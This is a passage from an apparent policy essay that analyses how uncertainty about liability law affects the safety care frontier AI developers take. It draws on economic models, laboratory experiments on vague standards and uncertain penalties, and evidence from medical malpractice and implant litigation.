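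## Does it matter what the firm is uncertain about?

Calfee and Craswell combined every doubt about liability into one probability. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, separate those doubts into the same four unknowns that a developer faces: what the law requires, how accurately a court will measure its conduct, whether anyone will enforce the law, and how large the sanction will be. They also ask whether uncertainty costs the firm money, whereas Calfee and Craswell asked whether it leads the firm to take the right amount of care. These are separate questions because uncertainty that makes a firm poorer can make the public either safer or worse off.

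### When uncertainty costs the firm money

Enforcers cannot pursue everyone, so they tend to go after the worst violations. Baker and Raskolnikov call this targeted enforcement and think it common among regulators, prosecutors and plaintiffs' lawyers, because flagrant violations are easier to prove and may bring larger awards. In their model a firm takes care x, and the enforcer later decides that the law required a. The chance of enforcement equals the shortfall, a − x, and is zero if the firm took enough care. The firm minimises

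c(x) + S · E[max(a − x, 0)]

where c(x) is the cost of care, S is the sanction and E is the average over everything the enforcer might decide.

A firm gains nothing by far exceeding the standard rather than barely meeting it, but it is much more likely to have to pay if it falls far short than if it barely misses. A wider spread of possible standards around the same average therefore makes the bad outcomes worse without making the good ones better.

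Suppose each week of missing safety tests adds five percentage points to the chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit. If a developer knows the court will require 12 weeks, each week it skips costs it $5 million in expected damages. Now suppose the court is equally likely to require 6 weeks or 18. Between 6 and 18 weeks, another week of testing saves only $2.5 million in expected damages, because it helps only if the court requires 18.

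| Cost of a week's testing | Standard | Weeks the developer tests | Testing plus expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 12 weeks | 12 | $24 million |
| $2 million | 6 or 18 weeks | 18 | $36 million |
| $3 million | 12 weeks | 12 | $36 million |
| $3 million | 6 or 18 weeks | 6 | $48 million |

Uncertainty costs the developer $12 million in both cases, but it leads to six more weeks of testing when a week costs $2 million and six fewer when a week costs $3 million. So even a sincere complaint from a company that vague law is expensive may not show whether the law is making its products safer.

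The same result holds if the chance of enforcement is fixed and the sanction grows with the shortfall, as punitive damages sometimes do. It also holds if the standard is clear but the court measures the firm's care with error. When neither the chance of enforcement nor the sanction depends on the size of the shortfall, more uncertainty can help or hurt the firm. For instance, a developer that would certainly fail a clear standard may benefit from some uncertainty.

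As evidence, Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which three-quarters of 2,580 businesses said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on tax planning. That fits the theory, but managers who are themselves cautious would give the same answer, and answering the survey didn't commit the businesses to paying more tax.

It is unclear how well targeting describes AI litigation. A plaintiff's lawyer can easily see how badly someone was hurt, but usually needs months of discovery to learn how far the developer's precautions fell short. If lawyers choose cases by how severe the injury is, the chance of a suit depends less on the shortfall than it does in the model. A state attorney general who can demand internal documents before suing can more easily target the least careful developer.

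### Compliance without a known optimum

Calfee and Craswell's question makes sense only if someone can say what the right amount of care is. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects that in many fields nobody can. His main example is a tax penalty for American companies that move abroad without "substantial business activities" in their new home country. No economic theory identifies the ideal amount of such activity, so it makes little sense to ask whether a company has too much or too little. He instead defines compliance as the probability that a company's position would survive a challenge.

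In Raskolnikov's simulations, and in his reruns of Calfee and Craswell's, greater certainty generally raises compliance. The worked example in the previous section shows how this can happen even when greater certainty reduces spending on care. As the standard deviation rises from $5 million to $20 million, the firm increases its spending from $110 million to $122 million, yet its chance of having met the standard falls from 98% to 86%. With a standard deviation of $200 million, the chance is only 47%. Raskolnikov admits that simulations are not a proof, but the pattern held for several shapes of distribution.

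This measure suits frontier AI in one respect, because experts disagree so widely about the risks that nobody can calculate optimal care. But a developer's compliance score can rise just because the law has become clearer, even if its models are no safer.

Raskolnikov also argues that lawyers advising on a vague law tend to converge on a shared reading even without government guidance, which makes their clients feel more certain than they should. Clients then press for permission to do a little less, and the shared reading becomes more lenient over time. A regulator can stop this by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it remains unclear. Only a few companies build frontier models, so their lawyers could quickly form a shared reading, and there are few verdicts to correct it.

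### Uncertainty that makes no difference, and uncertainty that helps

Suppose a developer thinks that either 10% or 50% of injured people will sue, with equal probability. On average it expects to pay for 30% of the harm, just as it would if it knew that 30% would sue. A risk-neutral firm would therefore spend the same on care in both cases and have the same expected costs. The same is true if an award is equally likely to be $1 billion or $9 billion rather than certain to be $5 billion.

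This claim is about the spread around an average, but the average also matters a great deal. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of $20 million, a firm at optimal care saved $2.49 in expected damages by spending another dollar on care. If only 40% of victims sued, the firm would save about $1 and would no longer have a reason to overcomply.

The published abstract of Baker and Raskolnikov limits the result to detection that varies with enforcers' resources and sanctions that vary for legally irrelevant reasons. The result therefore does not cover a developer whose own choices make harm easier or harder to trace, or one that could not pay the largest award. If the award were equally likely to be $1 billion or $9 billion, a company with $5 billion would pay either $1 billion or everything it has, an average of $3 billion, so it would prefer that gamble to a certain bill for $5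 billion.

Baker and Raskolnikov argue that governments that want to keep companies uncertain should vary the rate of inspection rather than make the standard vague, because a vague standard raises a risk-neutral firm's costs and a varying inspection rate does not. A state could publish exactly which tests it requires of AI developers and keep its inspection schedule secret.

A firm can even gain from a vague law if it needs permission before it acts. Suppose an agency rejects any plan that falls short of its view of the law and is cautious about plans that barely meet it, so each week of testing beyond the requirement adds five percentage points to the chance of approval. A developer that proposes 15 weeks of testing has a 15% chance if the agency requires 12. If the agency is equally likely to require 6 weeks or 18, the developer has a 45% chance at 6 weeks and none at 18, which averages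 22.5%. An extremely strict agency hurts the developer no more than a slightly too strict one, because both refuse the plan.

Baker and Raskolnikov base the assumption of caution partly on private conversations with former officials, and concede that it is hard to prove. None of the three state AI statutes requires approval before a release. Florida has asked its court to order outside oversight, which would come closer to an approval requirement. Under such an order, OpenAI might have less reason to want a precise standard than it does now.

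### Two developers with different costs

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci identify two mechanisms by which uncertainty leads firms with different costs to take different amounts of care.

One is the smoothing channel. Under a known standard, liability ends abruptly once a firm complies, so firms with very different costs all stop there. Uncertainty makes expected liability fall gradually as care increases, so each firm stops where further care would cost it more than it saves. This is still true if courts award damages only for the extra harm caused by falling short, but then every firm stops below its own ideal level of care.

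The other mechanism, the projection channel, depends on what firms believe. A firm may know that the law requires the level of care appropriate to an average firm but not know an average firm's costs, so it treats its own costs as evidence. A firm with low safety costs infers that other firms' costs are probably fairly low too and expects a demanding standard, while a firm with high safety costs expects a lenient one. Both are partly wrong about the law, but their mistakes move each of them towards the level of care appropriate to its own costs.

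The table applies Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's formulas to the previous section's two developers. One buys safety at half the average price, perhaps because it already has good testing tools, and the other pays double the average. Care is still valued at the average price. In the last two rows, firms are assumed to start with only a vague idea of typical costs.

| What the developers believe | Care if safety is cheap ($ million) | Care if safety is dear ($ million) | Total cost of care and harm ($ million) |
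|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for each | 141 | 71 | 424 |
| Both know that the standard is 100 | 100 | 100 | 450 |
| Both have the same doubts, centred on 100 | 132 | 66 | 425 |
| Each infers the standard from its own costs | 142 | 76 | 425 |
| Each infers the standard from both firms' costs | 119 | 88 | 433 |

When each developer sees only its own costs, the one with lower safety costs expects the court to require about $119 million of care, and its rival expects about $69 million. If they can see each other's costs, they draw the same conclusion about the standard, so projection no longer separates them. Smoothing still separates them, but the gap is less than half as large.

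Frontier developers resemble that last case. They hire one another's staff and read one another's test results, and the new state statutes require the large ones to publish safety frameworks. Each knows far more about its rivals than the drivers and small businesses for whom a reasonable-person standard was designed know about one another. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci expect that experience with the law may correct the beliefs that projection depends on, and that smoothing may last longer.

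Projection can also mislead. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's example, the law penalises "abnormally dangerous" activities, and people whose own activities are dangerous underestimate how abnormal they are. A developer used to rushed releases could similarly misjudge what counts as reasonable testing. Self-interest may distort its guess further, since it would like to believe that the law requires only what it already planned to do.

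The model also takes each firm's costs as given. But a firm can make safety expensive for itself by never building a safety team, and it would be odd to count its lower care as a benefit of vague law. The case for differentiation is stronger when costs differ because of something the firm did not choose, such as its size.

### Can uncertainty screen out the worse projects?

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, looks at all-or-nothing choices, which matter for AI because releasing a model's weights is one. In his example, from European competition law, certain restrictive contracts are exempt if the firms' market shares are below 30%, but a firm cannot be sure what share the European Commission will calculate because that depends on how the Commission defines the market.

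Suppose the penalty is $100 million. If everyone could predict the Commission's estimate, a firm with a 25% share would use the contract even if it gained only $10 million, and a firm with a 35% share would refrain even if it stood to gain $90 million. If instead the Commission has a 20% chance of putting the smaller firm above the line and an 80% chance of putting the larger firm above it, the smaller firm expects to pay $20 million, so it drops a contract worth $10 million. The larger firm expects to pay $80 million, so it goes ahead with a contract worth $90 million. Uncertainty therefore deters the less valuable contract but not the more valuable one.

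Lang proves that a limited amount of such uncertainty raises welfare when the authority cannot see how much a firm gains from the action, but each firm knows both its gain and its own circumstances. He also assumes that average harm rises faster than average benefit as the circumstances become more suspicious, that the authority has put the threshold in the best place, and that the penalty is either fixed or jumps at the threshold. In his numerical examples, the best amount of uncertainty raised welfare by 30% to 305%. He warns that the benefit does not keep growing as uncertainty increases, and that firms may waste money on safeguards and evidence.

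The effect of legal uncertainty depends on how much the firm knows about its own conduct. *The Welfare Effects of Legal Uncertainty and its Implications for Enforcement Procedures* (Katsoulacos and Ulph, 2010) compares firms that know whether their conduct is harmful, and so whether an authority is likely to object, with firms that know only how often the authority objects on average. Uncertainty can improve welfare when firms are better informed, because those doing harm face the higher risk. When every firm expects the same risk, harmful and harmless conduct are discouraged equally, and welfare is lower. For uncertainty to improve welfare in this way in AI cases, juries would have to be more likely to condemn dangerous releases than safe ones, and developers would have to know which kind they were planning.

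Some of this might hold for the release of weights. A developer near the legal threshold might drop a release that would bring it little and go ahead with one that many researchers and businesses wanted. But part of a developer's gain from a release comes from taking customers from rivals, which doesn't benefit society as a whole. Developers choosing releases by private gain would therefore favour those that most help them compete. Also, no authority has set a threshold for most of the dangers at issue, let alone set it at the best level.

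### When nobody knows the odds

In all these models, the firm has probabilities to work with. Economists use "ambiguity" for cases in which the probabilities are unknown. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A developer estimating whether a new kind of agent will cause a disaster faces ambiguity, like someone betting on the second urn.

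Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, brought this idea into accident law. The injurer has a best estimate of the probability of an accident, π, but does not fully trust it. It gives its estimate a weight of 1 − δ and divides the remaining δ between the worst case and the best case. The share that goes to the worst case is α, so a complete pessimist has an α of one and a complete optimist has an α of zero. The injurer acts as if the probability of an accident were

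δα + (1 − δ)π

When accidents are rare, a little pessimism distorts care far more than a little optimism. Suppose π is 1% and δ is 10%. The pessimist acts as though the probability were 10.9%, and the optimist as though it were 0.9%. *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016) gives an example in which care under strict liability is proportional to this figure, so the pessimist takes almost eleven times the optimal care and the optimist takes 10% too little.

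Ambiguity affects care less under negligence than under strict liability. Chakravarty and Kelsey find that a pessimist takes exactly the care the court has specified, because doing so removes the threat of liability. A mild optimist does the same, since even a discounted risk of paying the whole loss is worth avoiding. In their example with a one-in-four chance of an accident, a complete optimist meets the standard unless δ is above about 94%. Teitelbaum also concludes that negligence is more robust to ambiguity, though neither rule is generally efficient. Mondello, in *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, is less sure, because if the judge and the regulator disagree, the better rule depends on how optimistic the injurer is.

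These results for negligence need a standard that the injurer knows, which is exactly what a frontier developer lacks. It is possible to combine the two theories. Suppose the developer can estimate harm but does not trust its estimate of the standard, and believes that no amount of care rules out liability. With Teitelbaum's weights, Calfee and Craswell's condition at optimal care becomes

C′ = δ(1 − α) + (1 − δ)(G − g·l)

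For a complete pessimist, the δ(1 − α) term vanishes and the rest shrinks. The developer is still pushed towards too much or too little care, but less strongly, because it treats part of its liability as unavoidable and so has a reason to reduce the harm itself. A complete optimist has an extra reason to cut care, equal to δ, because it gives some weight to escaping liability whatever it does.

It is hard to predict whether the people running AI companies will avoid ambiguity or seek it. *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?* (Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo, 2017) predicts that managers who dislike uncertainty will invest too much in precautions. In experiments reviewed by Chakravarty and Kelsey, most people avoid ambiguity, but a minority seek it, most often when the choice involves losses or very unlikely events. Accidents usually involve both. Founders of AI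 companies may also be more optimistic than most people, although some have warned publicly that the technology could be catastrophic.

A developer and its potential victims may disagree about how likely harm is. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, shows that strict liability makes precautions depend on the injurer's beliefs, while negligence makes them depend on the victim's. A developer convinced that its model is harmless would therefore take little care under strict liability with ordinary damages, however worried everyone else was.

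### Sorting the developer's uncertainties

The table gives the predictions for a developer that can pay what a court awards. In the rows about required care and measured care, the effects on the developer's costs assume that plaintiffs or regulators pursue the worst offenders.

| What the developer does not know | Effect on its costs | Effect on its care |
|---|---|---|
| How much care a court will require against a familiar danger, such as conversations about suicide | Higher | More, if a margin of safety is affordable |
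| How much care a court will require against a new danger, such as an agent's attack on another company | Higher | Less, if the range of possible standards is very wide |
| How accurately a court will measure its care | Higher | More if errors are small, less if they are large |
| How many victims will sue, around a given average | None | None |
| How large the award will be, around a given average | None | None |
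| How much a cautious licensing agency will require | Lower | Either way |
| How likely the model is to cause harm | Depends on its temperament | More if it is pessimistic, less if it is optimistic |

One developer can face several dangers at once. If it has a limited number of safety researchers, it has a reason to assign them to the dangers whose legal standard it can roughly guess, and to neglect the unfamiliar ones.

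## What happened when these predictions were tested?

Researchers have tested parts of the theory on students, online workers, doctors and makers of medical devices. In laboratory experiments, they can increase legal uncertainty while holding everything else constant, but participants have only a few dollars at stake. Doctors and device makers have much more at stake, but most studies of them measure the effects of more or less liability, not of vaguer law.

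### Widening the range of possible standards

*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) came closest to testing Calfee and Craswell's main prediction. Participants chose how much of an activity to undertake, much as a driver chooses a speed, and a threshold they did not control served as the legal standard. Hoeppner and Lyhs made this threshold more and more variable and compared participants' choices with the best choice under an efficient standard.

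People overcomplied when the threshold varied a little, choosing less of the activity than was optimal, but undercomplied by choosing too much when it varied more. The earlier worked example showed the same shift. Caution alone does not easily explain it, because a cautious person should find greater uncertainty more frightening.

Choices that complied with the standard also became steadily rarer as its variability grew, as Raskolnikov's simulations would suggest. But in the laboratory, even minimal variability made individual behaviour erratic, and the standard stopped coordinating people's choices. This fits the model badly, because in theory identical firms facing a slightly uncertain standard should all add the same margin of safety. Erratic choices by millions of drivers partly cancel out, so the average determines how many accidents happen, but with only a handful of frontier developers,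 one that takes far too little care could be enough for a disaster.

Hoeppner's *List of Publications & Research Projects* (2021) still listed the experiment as a working paper five years later. A single laboratory result also can't be used to find the point at which a real company would go from taking too much care to taking too little, because "low variability" in a game can't be converted into weeks of safety testing.

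### Making the penalty uncertain

*The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) tested uncertainty about the penalty, while making clear what counted as a violation. (Tom Baker is not the Baker who later wrote with Raskolnikov.) The experiment gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 27 choices each. In every choice, a student could keep 40 shekels, then about $8, or take another 30 and risk a fine. At the end, the computer picked two of the choices at random to be played for real money, and the students settled any gambles with a coin and a ten-sided die.

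The fine could be a known amount, such as 50 shekels, a coin toss between 40 and 60, or either 40 or 60 with odds the student did not know. The chance of detection varied in the same three ways. For example, it could be a known 30%, a coin toss between 20% and 40%, or either 20% or 40% with unknown odds. If the unknown odds are treated as even, the average penalty was the same in all nine combinations. The table shows how often students took the extra money, as a share of the 132 choices made in each combination.

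| | Known fine | Coin toss between two fines | Two fines, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chance of detection | 57% | 40% | 37% |
| Coin toss between two chances | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Two chances, unknown odds | 39% | 33% | 23% |

Students always stood to gain on average by taking the money, but they took it much less often when the penalty was uncertain. In the most profitable version of the choice, 37 of the 44 students took the money when they knew both the fine and the chance of detection, and 23 did when they didn't know the odds of either. Raising the average penalty from 6 shekels to 15 without adding uncertainty had nearly the same effect, reducing the number to 24.

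A cautious person has good reason to dislike an unpredictable fine. The effect of uncertainty about detection is more surprising, because a coin toss between a 20% and a 40% chance of being caught is the same as a 30% chance. The models in the previous section therefore predicted that this uncertainty would not affect care, but it did change these students' choices. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar finding by DeAngelo and Charness, whose participants broke the speed limit less often in a driving game when the chance of punishment was less certain.

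Moving from a coin toss to unknown odds made a smaller difference, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.10 for the fine and 0.07 for detection). So the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that people fear unknown odds more than known ones.

Harel had predicted the opposite in earlier work with Uzi Segal. People who face only losses tend to gamble, so he expected criminals to prefer an uncertain sentence to a certain one of the same average length. In this experiment, however, breaking the rule also brought a profit. Baker and colleagues think the students saw the fine as making that profit less reliable, and people tend to be cautious about gains. A company deciding whether to release an AI model is in a similar position, since it weighs revenue against possible damages. When it later decides whether to withdraw a model that may already have caused harm, it may see only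 losses, which could lead it to gamble.

The students could only take the money or leave it. They could not improve their odds by partly holding back, so the experiment did not test whether people leave a margin of safety. Baker and colleagues also warn against generalising from gambles over a few dollars to large ones, and they deliberately presented the choice without a crime or a victim.

### When the law itself supplies an excuse

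Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, surveyed several hundred students in Israel and the United States to compare uncertainty about enforcement with uncertainty about what the law means. Each student read one version of the same hypothetical scenario. In some versions the law was clear but the authorities enforced it imperfectly, while in others its content was imprecise. The expected sanction was the same in every version. Students were less willing to comply when the law's content was imprecise.

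Feldman and Teichman's result is evidence against multiplying all the legal probabilities together, as Calfee and Craswell did, and expecting the product to predict behaviour. It does not show that people comply less with a vague law than with a clear one that the state always enforces, because the study compared one source of uncertainty with another. The students were also predicting their own behaviour, with nothing at stake.

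One possible explanation is that vague law provides an excuse. People who stretch a vague law can believe they complied, whereas people who break a clear one know they are breaking it. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, removed penalties for rule-breaking so that only this kind of motive remained. They asked 1,620 Americans to move a circle across a screen, past a traffic light and over a finish line. Each started with £1.00 and lost five pence a second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds.

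When the light went straight from red to green, 58% of participants waited for green. When it turned yellow after nine seconds, only 39% did, although going on yellow saved just 15 pence. The number who jumped the red light was almost the same in both cases. The additional violations came from people who were willing to wait at red but used the yellow light as a pretext to go early.

Other people's behaviour could provide a pretext too. Compliance was also 39% when the light never turned yellow but participants saw somebody else go after nine seconds. Combining the yellow light with seeing somebody go early reduced compliance no more than either did alone. Seeing somebody obey the rule raised compliance only slightly, to 64%. In a separate study of 1,606 people, Molleman and colleagues found that the yellow light made participants expect less disapproval of going early.

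How ambiguous this rule was is debatable, because yellow is not green and anyone who read the instructions literally knew what to do. The experiment probably measures people's readiness to use an excuse better than it measures honest doubt about what a rule requires. That readiness matters for frontier developers, which watch one another's releases closely. If one company cuts its testing short and nobody knows whether the law allowed it, its rivals can use both its example and the unclear law as excuses. Unlike the people at the traffic light, though, they also have lawyers and potential plaintiffs to worry about.

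### Why uncertain penalties and vague standards had different effects

Baker and colleagues found that uncertainty improved compliance, Feldman and Teichman found less compliance when the content of the law was uncertain, and Hoeppner and Lyhs found both effects in turn. The results differ mostly because the teams varied different things. Baker and colleagues noted that their own experiment concerned uncertainty about detection and sanctions, while Calfee and Craswell had studied uncertainty about the content of the standard.

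An unpredictable fine for an obvious violation gives people an additional reason to obey. Doubt about the standard does too, since they may violate it by accident, but it also lets them hope that they already comply. In Hoeppner and Lyhs's results, fear of an accidental violation seems to outweigh this hope when the range of possible standards is narrow, and the reverse seems true when the range is wide.

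Baker and colleagues' experiment also involved much less uncertainty than a frontier AI developer faces. The chance of detection stayed within ten percentage points of its average, and the fine within ten shekels of its average. A developer doesn't know whether a court will impose billions of dollars in damages or find no duty at all.

If the laboratory pattern holds for companies, a clear duty with an unpredictable penalty should deter better than a vague duty with a predictable one. For safety frameworks, the new state AI statutes are closer to the second combination, since they set a published maximum fine for breaking vague promises.

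### Courts that make mistakes

Courts can also misjudge what a defendant did. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) studied this with 192 students at the University of Milan-Bicocca. One player could steal €10 from another. A computer acted as the court and imposed a €10 fine, but the thief kept the stolen money.

In the first study, 48 students repeatedly chose whether to steal under different courts. When the court made no mistakes, 29% stole, even though the fine wiped out the gain. When the court let half of the thieves go, 81% stole. When it caught every thief but also fined half of the honest players, 87% stole. When it made both mistakes a quarter of the time, 77% stole.

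Wrongful fines weaken deterrence, even though they seem to add to punishment, because honesty no longer protects players from being fined. A careful developer that loses a negligence case is in the same position as an honest player who is fined. This result supports the models of all-or-nothing decisions that Schwartz described.

Wrongful fines looked slightly worse than wrongful acquittals, and a second study, in which 144 new students each chose once, explained why.

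| The court's mistake | Starting money | An honest player ends with | A thief ends with | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets half of the thieves go | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75% |
| Fines half of the honest | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 92% |
| Lets half of the thieves go | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94% |
| Fines half of the honest | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 78% |

Stealing gained €5 on average in every row. Over 90% of students stole when that gain could save them from ending with nothing, and about three-quarters did when they would have at least €10 anyway. After Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted for this difference, the type of mistake had no effect. The students were more anxious about money when they had less of it, and they showed no special resentment of wrongful punishment. A well-funded AI company should therefore respond about equally to the two mistakes, unless the damages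 are large enough to threaten its survival.

Rizzolli and Stanca set the probability of each error themselves, whereas real judges and juries decide how readily to find liability, knowing what the finding will cost the defendant. Feess and colleagues had participants play both potential offenders and judges. One player could take money set aside for charity, and it also sometimes disappeared by chance. Another player, who saw only that the money was gone, decided whether to punish the first.

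Suppose a share φ of players take the money, and that money left alone vanishes with probability q. When the money is missing, the chance that the accused player is innocent is

π = (1 − φ)q / (φ + (1 − φ)q)

If 30% take the money and it disappears by chance 20% of the time, π is about 32%. In Feess and colleagues' model, a judge punishes only if

π · α · F ≤ (1 − π) · A

where F is the fine, A is the amount taken, and α measures how much more the judge minds punishing the innocent than freeing the guilty. A judge who minds both mistakes equally would in this case impose a fine of up to about twice the amount taken. If the law required a larger fine, the judge would acquit.

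The results matched the theory. Higher fines made the judges punish less often, but only when they were unsure who was guilty. This offset part of the deterrence the higher fines should have provided. Uncertainty increased violations even after the judges had adapted to it.

Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, used a similar game and found that judges responded to the quality of the evidence but not to the size of the sanction. Potential violators responded strongly to the expected chance of punishment but not to its size. But Feess and colleagues describe an experiment by Friesen in which participants chose between paying for compliance and risking an inspection, much as a regulated firm does. Raising the fine deterred them more than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment did.

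The experiments don't settle whether very large damages would make juries hesitate. In a case like *Raine*, jurors might be more willing to find liability because the money would go to a bereaved family. A request to shut down a company's model development seems more likely to produce the reluctance that Feess and colleagues observed, because the order would be drastic and compensate nobody.

### Doctors and malpractice law

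American doctors have long worked under a vague standard that courts apply after a patient is harmed. States have changed their malpractice laws at different times, so economists can compare doctors in states that changed them with doctors elsewhere. Most of these reforms changed how much doctors might have to pay but left the standard of care as vague as before.

Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) examined elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that directly limited liability, for instance by capping damages, medical spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care but their dependants can seek compensation. It found suggestive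 evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, again with no measurable harm to patients.

These results are the best-known signs of overcompliance outside the laboratory. The patients' stable health is the key evidence, because it suggests that the care doctors dropped had been of little benefit. The fall in spending alone does not establish overcompliance, because in Calfee and Craswell's model lower damages reduce care whether the defendant started with too much or too little.

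Currie and MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering led to more caesarean sections and more complications. There were fewer of both in states that limited the rule under which one defendant may have to pay the whole award, including other defendants' shares. That reform ties what a doctor pays more closely to the doctor's own conduct. So in obstetrics at least, some liability seems to have discouraged harmful procedures, and reducing liability across the board caused some harm.

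Courts traditionally held doctors to the standard of care in their own area, but many states later switched to a national standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) found that after the switch, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%, with no noticeable change in patients' health. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found that damage caps had at most a modest effect on the quality of care, and that doctors seemed to respond more to a change in the standard.

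This is good evidence that professionals pay attention to what the law requires, even when courts enforce it only after harm. But the reform replaced one customary standard with another, and it is unclear whether doctors became more or less certain of how a court would rule, so it does not test the effect of vagueness either. The reform also depended on a settled national practice for doctors to copy, which frontier developers do not yet have.

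Doctors also have unusual reasons to take too much care. Patients' insurers often pay for an additional scan, and the doctor or hospital may earn money from it. Liability insurers pay most malpractice awards, so doctors who practise defensively are probably trying to avoid the time, stress and damage to their reputation that a suit brings. An AI developer pays for its own testing and loses sales while it delays a release, so a developer whose precautions are expensive should need a stronger threat to be as overcautious.

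### A supplier that stopped supplying

Liability can also lead companies to leave a market, as it did in the medical implant industry. In the 1980s a small firm called Vitek made jaw implants coated with a material that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants failed. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a tiny amount of raw material for each device. DuPont largely won in court, but only after years of litigation. It and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

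*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patents on polymers did not change significantly. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that shielded most suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

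This was a change in exposure to liability, and patents measure invention rather than safety, so the study cannot show whether the surviving implants were safer. It does show that a company may leave a market when taking care offers it little protection. Leaving was the obvious precaution for DuPont because it did not design the implants, could do little to make them safer, and made only trivial sales to implant makers compared with the cost of defending the suits.

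A frontier developer is unlikely to leave the market in the same way, because it designs its own models and they provide most of its income. A data supplier, or a cloud company that rents computers to AI developers, is more like DuPont. A developer might withdraw a single low-revenue use, such as medical advice or companionship for teenagers, if it could not reduce its liability affordably. That would make the public safer only if people did not turn to something worse.

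### How much applies to AI developers

None of these studies observed AI developers, and a student with 40 shekels differs considerably from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Arlen and Talley, in *Experimental Law and Economics*, argue that how closely an experiment needs to match the real-world setting depends on the theory of decision-making behind it. If Hoeppner and Lyhs's participants were responding to incentives that any profit-seeker would face, their result may well carry over to a company that calculates its expected costs. Molleman and colleagues' result depends on shame, excuses and the example of others, which could work quite differently in a boardroom.

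Students feared a known 30% chance of detection less than a chance that could be either 20% or 40%. This finding seems the least likely to apply to companies, whose lawyers and economists can work out that the two are equivalent. But professional advice does not remove uncertainty about the law. According to *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?*, lawyers will often disagree widely about the probability that a court will rule one way, and their estimates tend to follow their own view of how the case should come out. An experiment with 215 law students and four cases largely supported this. Two developers with equally good lawyers might therefore receive quite different advice about the same release, and a general counsel who thinks the company's testing is reasonable will probably overestimate the chance that a jury will agree.

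The students worked alone. If practising lawyers settle on the same reading, as Raskolnikov expects, their advice will be more uniform but not necessarily more accurate.

The size and rarity of the harm are harder to adjust for. Baker and colleagues' participants faced a chance of detection between 5% and 60%, and they could see every possible outcome on the screen. A developer considering a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe has to make its own estimate of the probability. Baker and colleagues cite research in which people who usually gamble to avoid a loss became cautious when the loss was very large and very unlikely. The same caution might lead a chief executive who believes the danger is real to take more care than the theory predicts.

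Doctors also have more experience with liability suits than AI developers do. Malpractice suits are common enough that most doctors know a colleague who has faced one, and hospitals can adjust their practices as verdicts arrive. The malpractice evidence is therefore a better guide to how developers respond to liability for chatbots' conversations with distressed teenagers, which have already led to many suits, than to how they respond to liability for an AI agent that attacks another company's servers.

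## What if the developer will never pay for most of the harm?

A developer whose AI agent attacks another company's servers may never pay for the damage. The victims may not find out which model was responsible, or the damage may exceed everything the developer owns. The share of harm paid is the fraction of the harm it causes that a developer expects to pay for, given these possibilities. A small drop in this share may reduce care only slightly, but sometimes it makes a developer stop trying to satisfy the courts.

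### How a cautious firm gives up on the standard

In the earlier worked example, spending x million dollars on care left 10,000/x million of expected harm, and the firm believed that the court's standard was centred on the optimal $100 million. Now suppose that the firm expects to pay only a share q of what it owes. Its expected cost becomes

C(x) = x + q · (1 − G(x)) · 10,000/x

where G(x) is still the chance that x satisfies the court. The table gives the care that minimises this cost, in millions of dollars, for three degrees of uncertainty about the standard.

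| Share of harm paid | Known standard of 100 | Standard deviation of 20 | Standard deviation of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 122 | 84 |
| 50% | 100 | 108 | 59 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| 30% | 100 | 58 | 46 |
| 20% | 45 | 45 | 37 |

With a standard deviation of $20 million, reducing the share of the harm that the firm pays for at first only removes its excess care, which is gone at a share of about 40%. Its care then drops sharply, from $92 million at a share of 36% to $68 million at 35%.

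The firm can spend about $100 million on care and have an even chance of owing nothing, or spend about $58 million and almost certainly lose in court if harm occurs. If it would pay 40% of the harm when found liable, the first plan costs $120 million in care and expected liability, and the second costs $126 million. If it would pay 30%, the first costs $115 million and the second $109 million. The first plan requires the same spending on care whatever the share, but escaping liability saves the firm less when the share is smaller. Once the share is low enough to make the second plan cheaper, the firm stops trying to meet the standard and spends only enough to reduce the part of the harm it will pay for.

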